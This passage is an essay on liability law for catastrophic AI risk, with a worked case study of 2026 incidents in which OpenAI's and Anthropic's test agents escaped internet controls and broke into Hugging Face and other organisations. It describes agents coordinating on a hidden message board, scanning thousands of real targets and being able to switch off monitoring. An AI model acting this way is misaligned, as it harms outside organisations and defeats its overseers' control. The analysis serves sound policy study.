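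Other developers are a larger source of money. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would impose "shared residual liability" on frontier companies, modelled on the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. If Alder couldn't pay for a disaster, its competitors would have to contribute, so Birch would have a reason to care how Alder tests its models.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, concedes that extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums, because an insurer would go bankrupt in the catastrophe too. Punitive damages could partly solve this by turning some of the catastrophic risk into larger awards in smaller cases. An insurer would survive those awards, so it would have to price them into its premiums.

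### Do insurers make anyone safer?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would copy more from the rules for nuclear power. Under his plan, a developer would be liable without proof of fault for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Victims could sue only the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

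Trout argues that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a legal cap on liability well above that wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them scale back their work. Weil replies that the nuclear model makes sense if the main purpose is to compensate victims. He wants AI developers to bear the extreme risks because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas engineers know how to make a reactor safe. The two plans may differ less in practice, because Weil's uncapped awards are also limited to what the developer and its insurer can pay.

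Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers, for example, send specialised engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry also has its own safety body. When a power company's two top executives ignored warnings, this body shared the warnings with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the executives' removal. Weil similarly prefers insurers to safety auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses money when it wrongly judges a company safe.

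Insurers don't always behave this well. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information. He now favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, sold by a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

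Trout has also changed his mind about how much a company's inability to pay matters. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their AI companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on overconfidence and the race to win customers. This is a problem for Weil too, since an executive who thinks the winner of the race will decide humanity's future may not care much about a 1% chance of bankruptcy. A rule against releasing uninsured models would probably affect such a person more than the damages award would.

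### Waiting for somebody to get hurt

Alder's quick test in the first section endangered a whole continent but injured nobody. Under Weil's method, Alder would pay nothing for it, because there is no plaintiff. Cedar, whose model escaped and stopped only because a server was down, would also pay nothing. Weil calls the drug trial in his example a near miss, but unlike these two cases, it had victims.

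The worst dangers may also come with the fewest warnings. Weil accepts that a system more capable than the one in his drug trial might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for medicines.

Developers could also prevent the warning shots without preventing the catastrophe. Alder could stop its agents from recruiting patients, which would avoid the lawsuit but leave the agents just as willing to deceive people. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of the proposal, the reply to this worry is that the formula should give heavy weight to the link between the small harm and the large one. That would help a court decide which cases deserve a large award, but not if the developer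 has prevented every case that would have qualified.

Trout thinks injuries linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find. He adds that developers can learn very little about what to fix from rare and unpredictable awards, so they may decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

The large awards help by giving victims a strong reason to sue. Hugging Face had business reasons to cooperate with OpenAI, but a drug-trial patient who could win $20 million might be harder to placate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. That would reduce victims' windfall, but a legislature would have to leave them enough to make suing worthwhile.

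### Asking jurors about one in a million

In an American trial, jurors would normally decide how much Alder owed. They would have to choose between experts who disagreed about a tiny probability. If they mistakenly put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Weil suggests that experts break the problem into possible routes to disaster. For each route, they would use some tests to estimate how likely the system was to be capable of it, and others to estimate how likely a capable system would be to take it. If there was a 1% chance that Alder's agent could shut down a continent's power grids, and a 0.01% chance that it would do so if it could, the combined probability is one in a million. Adding up the probabilities for all the routes gives a minimum, since the experts may have missed some routes.

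Weil wants the estimate to reflect the risk when the developer made its decision. Experts may use the accident to choose which routes to examine, but they shouldn't raise their probabilities because of it. The drawbridge experiment suggests that jurors would find this difficult, and they would need to hear that patients were sick to decide how much to award them. In his interview with AXRP, Weil is a little less strict, saying that the way a system failed can be evidence of what its developer should have known.

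He also replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks when they decide how strict to be, and must do so earlier and with less information. He adds that jurors needn't be accurate in every case, as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

The first reply is fair, but the second doesn't account for bankruptcy. Suppose half of all juries would underestimate the risk tenfold and award $10 billion, while the other half would overestimate it tenfold and award $1 trillion. The average award would be $505 billion, about five times what it should be. But an uninsured Alder can pay only $50 billion of the higher award, so it would pay $30 billion on average. With an accurate jury, it would pay the full $50 billion. Errors that don't lower the average award can still weaken the threat of damages, because companies benefit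 in full from the low awards and avoid paying much of the high ones.

### What American law allows

Current law would prevent most such awards because, as Weil acknowledges, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few people injured by AI could prove. This requirement further discourages developers from studying the danger, since a developer that never studied it might escape the award.

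Courts also hesitate to approve punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, because of the constitutional guarantee of due process. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's example and 10,000 to 1 for Alder's $100 billion award. Weil says some precedents support high multiples, but *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing the calculation on harm that never happened. Courts usually award punitive damages when a defendant has injured many people and few of them are likely to sue successfully.

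Weil argues in defence that one accepted purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough, and that conduct that risks catastrophe fits that description. State courts could change the rules, but not easily for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is more likely. Legislation would also let developers know the rules before the first accident. But a statute that removed the recklessness requirement would still have to comply with the Constitution, so Trout's doubts about due process would remain.

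### Liability for the harm that did happen

Other reforms would make it easier to win ordinary compensation. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers are strictly liable for resulting injuries, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous even when people are careful. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, made a similar case after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the category could conceivably cover frontier AI, but note that courts are reluctant to add activities to it.

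A legislature could decide the matter instead. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer that let others download its model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Birch's victims would no longer have to prove that it was careless, but Birch would still run out of money. Strict liability also wouldn't apply to the drug trial, the sort of small accident Weil's method depends on.

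Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence law is a better foundation than most scholars assume. It can cover a company that uses a dangerous model internally, fails to protect it from theft, or releases it for anyone to download, whereas product liability may require a sale. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test and damages millions of machines. They think existing law could plausibly make the company pay. Birch's victims could make a similar claim, since a jury might easily find that a reasonable company would have used the sealed network.

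Weil objects that courts usually ask narrow questions. If a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether she was texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that ran all the standard tests might therefore escape liability even if it should never have released the model. Strict liability would make the developer consider whether the release was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan worries that it would also lead developers to withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits than let companies impose the risks without paying for them.

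Under negligence law, developers usually have no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, so that victims wouldn't need to find the mistake in the developer's files. The law professor Anat Lior similarly says in Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine its software to find fault.

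### A lottery with better odds

Weil's method resembles the penal lottery that Lewis described, in which the offender's punishment depends on how the crime turns out. Suppose 100 developers each release an agent like Alder's. We would expect one to face a drug-trial lawsuit and a $100 billion award, while the other 99 pay nothing. Which developer pays depends on luck, but the amount depends almost entirely on the risk, since the $10 million of actual harm hardly affects the total.

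As in Lewis's lottery, the court doesn't have to think the loser is guiltier than the rest. The method also matches the threatened damages to the danger more closely than ordinary liability does, at least for a company that can pay. But no court examines the other 99 developers.

Trout would replace the lottery with a fee. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government in advance for the uninsurable risk, so each of the 100 would owe $1 billion whether or not anyone got hurt. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. Respondents would earn more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee and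 having mostly independent respondents. He admits that the method needs more testing.

The fee applies whether or not anyone is hurt, but it may measure risk too coarsely. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. If nothing else affected the fee, Alder would pay the same whether it tested a model on a live network or a sealed one. Weil doubts that a tax could track the risk of particular decisions well, and prefers lawsuits partly because a court can examine what one company did. But a court could examine the quick test only if somebody got hurt.

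## A worked case: the AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Alder's quick test came with an agreed risk of 1%, but anyone judging these two companies has to rely on their own reports, news stories and lawsuits that no court has decided.

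### From the first warning to the break-in

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. The company wanted to measure how well its models could attack computer systems, so it tested them without some of the safeguards in the versions it sells. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet, which the test rules prohibited. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and within five days they had broken into Hugging Face.

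Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

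Nobody disputes that the break-in happened. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work and found that about 700 agents took part. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, so outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warning in May and the response on 5 July.

Some of OpenAI's own admissions weaken its case. It had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that claim is about the version in use by late August, and the July version might have done worse. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Forlini quotes the technical report of the same day as using "could" instead, and only "should" admits a fault.

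### Three more break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company ran with a partner, Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. They attacked real organisations, mostly believing that everything they found was part of the exercise.

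The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Neither company noticed until Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July.

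Anthropic admits that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. It also reports that one model identified its target as real and continued, while its newest model stopped. This too is mainly the company's own account, although Anthropic said it was arranging for METR to review it.

### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The state makes these claims "based on information and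 belief", which means it thinks they are true but has yet to prove them.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company admitted this to the attorney general's office. The reported admission makes the claim somewhat stronger than a bare accusation, but it is still an allegation, and readers of the complaint can't tell how serious most of the cases were. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents that the state describes, involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a German website and Australian government sites.

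The accounts also conflict on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in its August report that its own alarm led it to the agents, and that it then told Hugging Face. Both versions could be partly true, since Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before the alarm. Officials can also get details wrong. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* points out that Pennsylvania's attorney general said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when OpenAI says it was for internal use only. Whether a law on releasing models applies could depend on that detail.

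OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seems to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### The harm done and the harm that was possible

Hugging Face said the agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials. It found no sign that they had altered the models, datasets or software that the public uses. The state alleges more harm elsewhere, including access to other organisations' employee records, which contained names, birth dates and addresses. In Anthropic's worst case, a model reached several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another of its cases, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. All this is a nuisance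 and an invasion of privacy, and some of it is probably expensive, but it is far less serious than 40,000 deaths.

Forlini mentions an attack on a bank or a hospital as a much worse outcome that might have occurred. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site that tracks incidents with AI agents, reports Bonta's warning that agents could hack into the power grid. These remarks describe what capable agents might do, but don't establish how likely these particular agents were to do it. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, and a hospital's computers would not have helped them.

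Two details make harm to a hospital less far-fetched. One of Anthropic's models, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 real ones before it broke into a company, and a hospital could easily have been among them. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents knocked out a service inside OpenAI even though they were using it themselves. An agent trying only to read a hospital's files might disable its network just as clumsily.

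### How large the risk looked beforehand

OpenAI's decision to restart after the incident of 5 July is the one to examine. On that date the company knew that it was testing agents that were unusually good at hacking, with reduced safeguards. It also had records showing that agents had reached the internet in May. Some of the 898 test questions may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The company seems to have understood only later that this drove agents to try increasingly reckless methods.

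A careful reasoner with the whole file would probably have put the chance of another escape at 10% or more. Hindsight may have influenced that estimate, as it did the verdicts in the drawbridge experiment, and it would now be hard to find a security expert who could check it without already knowing what happened. The employee's sighting in May is better evidence than the word "foreseeable" in a November complaint, because it was made at the time.

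The 80 losses of control are weaker evidence than they seem. They would be alarming if they happened in a few weeks of testing, but might not be if they were minor and spread over many millions of runs. An inquiry would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, when each loss occurred and when the company found out about it. If OpenAI discovered a June incident only in September, it didn't know about that incident in July.

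Anthropic reported that six of its 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company planning 100,000 such runs should expect about four break-ins. The runs weren't independent, because four of the six break-ins hit the same organisation in the same scenario. Anthropic didn't know the break-in rate beforehand, but it could have discovered the underlying fault by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet.

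Neither company estimated in its report how likely its tests were to kill anybody, so it isn't yet possible to judge whether the tests exceeded a risk limit like those for nuclear plants.

### Was it too much?

Anthropic fails almost any standard, because checking a connection is a very small burden compared with the harm of breaking into strangers' computers. Even Learned Hand's formula, which allows more risk than British safety law does, would require the check.

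OpenAI's case depends more on the numbers. Suppose running the monitoring software would have cost $1 million and lowered the chance of a break-in by 10 percentage points. Under Hand's formula, OpenAI should have run it if a break-in costs other people more than $10 million on average. Under the British approach, with a factor of ten in favour of safety, $1 million would be enough. If one break-in in 100 disabled a hospital network and killed 20 people, the deaths alone would average

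0.01 × 20 × $5 million = $1 million

per break-in, before anyone had paid to repair Hugging Face's servers. So with these figures the British approach requires the monitoring and Hand's formula might not. The figures are invented, and an inquiry would have to get the real ones from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI could reply that it was doing what other labs did. Hand addressed that argument too, in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, where he held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is widespread. But if every major lab had identified the challenge, OpenAI had too, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it complained of unfair treatment, because California would need a good reason to sue one developer and not another.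 The warnings in May and July might be that reason.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read the incidents as ordinary security failures. There are good reasons for this reading. An unchecked connection and monitoring that nobody had switched on are problems that security consultants routinely find, and Anthropic calls its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The reading fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents set up a message board, divided the work among hundreds of copies of themselves and argued about whether to go on, which ordinary software doesn't do.

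This reading affects how large the risk looks, because anyone who accepts it has less reason to treat the break-ins as a rehearsal for a catastrophe. But it doesn't excuse the companies. If the failures were ordinary, the precautions against them were too, and a company that leaves out ordinary precautions is easier to call negligent than one that faces a danger nobody had imagined.

### Who at OpenAI knew

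OpenAI's account resembles the earlier imaginary example of two engineers at Alder who each knew half of what made a test dangerous. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting one, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

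If this account is accurate, it supports a finding of negligence, because a company testing such models should make sure that anyone restarting a test knows about earlier escapes. It doesn't show recklessness, which requires that someone was aware of the risk. California alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a second lawsuit, which similarly claims that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them.

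"Ignored or missed" covers two possibilities that an inquiry would have to distinguish. A manager who missed the report from May was at most negligent, while one who read it, understood it and restarted the tests without monitoring was probably reckless. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened without knowing who received the report and who approved the restart. It's also unclear whether somebody chose to leave the monitoring off or it had never covered this kind of test.

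Anthropic's account contains no sign of anything worse than negligence. The company wrongly believed that its test environment was sealed, and its engineers could have discovered the mistake in an afternoon.

### What stopped it getting worse

The test under the near-miss rule is whether a safeguard that the developer had tested for the purpose limited the damage. OpenAI's main safeguard was the closed test environment, which the company says it had tested and validated, but the agents got out. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI can't take credit for that safeguard, because it belonged to the victim.

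The agents' narrow aims also helped. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI trained them, so it can claim a little credit for that. But hundreds of agents joined in, and nobody had planned to rely on other agents to restrain them.

Anthropic had even less protection. A public software registry's security system removed the harmful software after about an hour. Only the newest model stopped because it realised that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so they had done nothing to limit the damage. Other people's defences and the modest goal that Anthropic had set did most to limit the harm. The break-ins still did real harm, and in both companies' cases it was largely luck that they didn't do more.

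### Two other endings

Suppose OpenAI made the same decisions, but the agents gave up after failing to find a way into Hugging Face. Or suppose the agents broke into a hospital group's network while looking for help with the test, accidentally disabled it, and 20 patients died.

| | No break-in | What happened | Hospital network disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of restarting the tests | Same | Same | Same |
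| Negligent or reckless? | Same | Same | Same |
| Blame | Same, or less if results count | As above | Same, or more if results count |
| Compensation owed | None | Repairs and other losses | Those, and damages for the deaths |
| Report required under California's AI law | Probably not | No, officials said | Yes |
| Likely outside investigation | None | California and the EU | Many more, probably criminal as well |

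Verdicts would be most likely to go wrong on the first two rows. After 20 deaths, investigators would find the sighting in May much more ominous, and would soon say it had been ignored rather than missed. The deaths would be some evidence of how large the danger was, but no evidence that a particular manager had read a particular report.

If OpenAI's agents had not broken into Hugging Face, the likely error would have been the opposite one. OpenAI might have recorded the July tests as a success, with a note about an unreliable internal service. Something like this did happen at Anthropic. From April until 23 July, its agents had been breaking into other people's systems during tests that everybody involved believed had gone well. Without the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked for its own break-ins, which could have stayed hidden for much longer.

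Michael Moore, who thinks results add to blame, would assign more blame in some endings than in others but could still fault the restart in all of them. Compensation should differ most between the endings. A regulator's order should hardly differ, since in each case OpenAI needs to run its monitoring and make sure warnings reach the people who restart tests.

### Three routes through the law

California claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI's way of testing is a public nuisance, because it endangers computer systems and everyone who relies on them. It also claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. Stanciuc reports that the state wants an injunction, the profits from the conduct and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Counting each of the 80 losses of control as one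 would bring it to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, but it would be $2.5 billion if the court found that the company had misled a million customers and counted each of them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that its suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, along with the state's computer crime statute. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. LASST was not hacked, so it argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit.

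LASST also has to show that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a new Californian law that stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm by itself. Removing that defence doesn't prove that any human knew, so LASST alleges that employees or officers either actually knew or were wilfully blind. But wilful blindness usually requires a person to have thought the break-in highly probable, and a manager who never heard about the message board can hardly have thought so.

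*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The office was still assessing their replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines under the AI Act.

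The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest this. Exempting a laboratory experiment that can't hurt outsiders makes much more sense than exempting a test in which AI agents broke into four organisations, but a court has to apply the exemption as written. The break-ins also happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules.

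| Claim | What it is aimed at | Does it need an injury? |
|---|---|---|
| California, public nuisance | Endangering the public | No, on the state's theory |
| California, unfair competition | Misleading statements and unlawful business practices | No |
| LASST's suit | Breaking into computers | Yes, including a loss of LASST's own |
| EU inquiry | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks | No, if the research exemption doesn't apply |

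The nuisance claim and the EU inquiry come closest to judging the risk itself. If the agents had never got into Hugging Face, LASST would have no case. California could in theory still bring its nuisance claim, and the Commission could still ask for documents, but it's hard to see what would have led them to, since all three actions began after a break-in that made the news.

Even if a court finds the risk of a disaster too hard to estimate, the state could win an unfair competition claim by proving that OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it. But a developer could avoid such a claim by promising less, just as it can under the newer AI laws.

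### What the companies did next

Nothing OpenAI did in August could reduce the risk it took in July. Its later conduct can still affect the penalty, and it helps indicate whether the company will do the same thing again.

OpenAI locked away the research model, paused one kind of training on its newest models and, as of late August, was holding back its largest planned run of that training. It now requires monitoring for tests of any model at least as capable as the better-known model involved in the attack. After a severe alert, the people on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These measures address the faults the company admits. The training pause also delayed its work. A regulator would want that delay from a developer that had restarted its tests too soon, but OpenAI chose the pause itself and can decide when to end it.

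OpenAI's disclosures are harder to assess. The company told the public within about a day of tracing the attack to its own agents and gave outsiders records of the agents' reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But its first announcement described "a highly isolated environment" and left out the internet access that a team had seen in May. A week later, the company mentioned a small number of accounts at other services. By November, the state was alleging that OpenAI had warned dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems. The company may have honestly reported what it knew at each point, and a long investigation naturally turns up more.

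The attorney general says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public documents, blog posts and heavily edited messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The dispute matters because a developer that publishes long reports on one incident but withholds others is still hiding near-misses. Boone also reports the state's claim that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents in use inside the company could switch off monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the agents' ability to do so casts some doubt on a plan that relies so heavily on monitoring.

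Anthropic looked for problems without being forced to, and stopped the relevant tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in the manner of a blameless review, which just culture recommends for honest mistakes. Such a review is a good way to find faults inside a company, but a regulator can still find someone at fault.

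Under the near-miss rule, Anthropic looks like a negligent developer that reported promptly. If this was its first such failure in five years, a regulator should blame it, order it to check its partners' test environments and waive the fine. OpenAI also reported promptly once it understood what had happened, but it had restarted its tests after warnings, and some of the alleged 80 losses of control might count as earlier failures. Whether OpenAI should pay a fine, and how much, depends on who read the May report and what else the company has yet to disclose.
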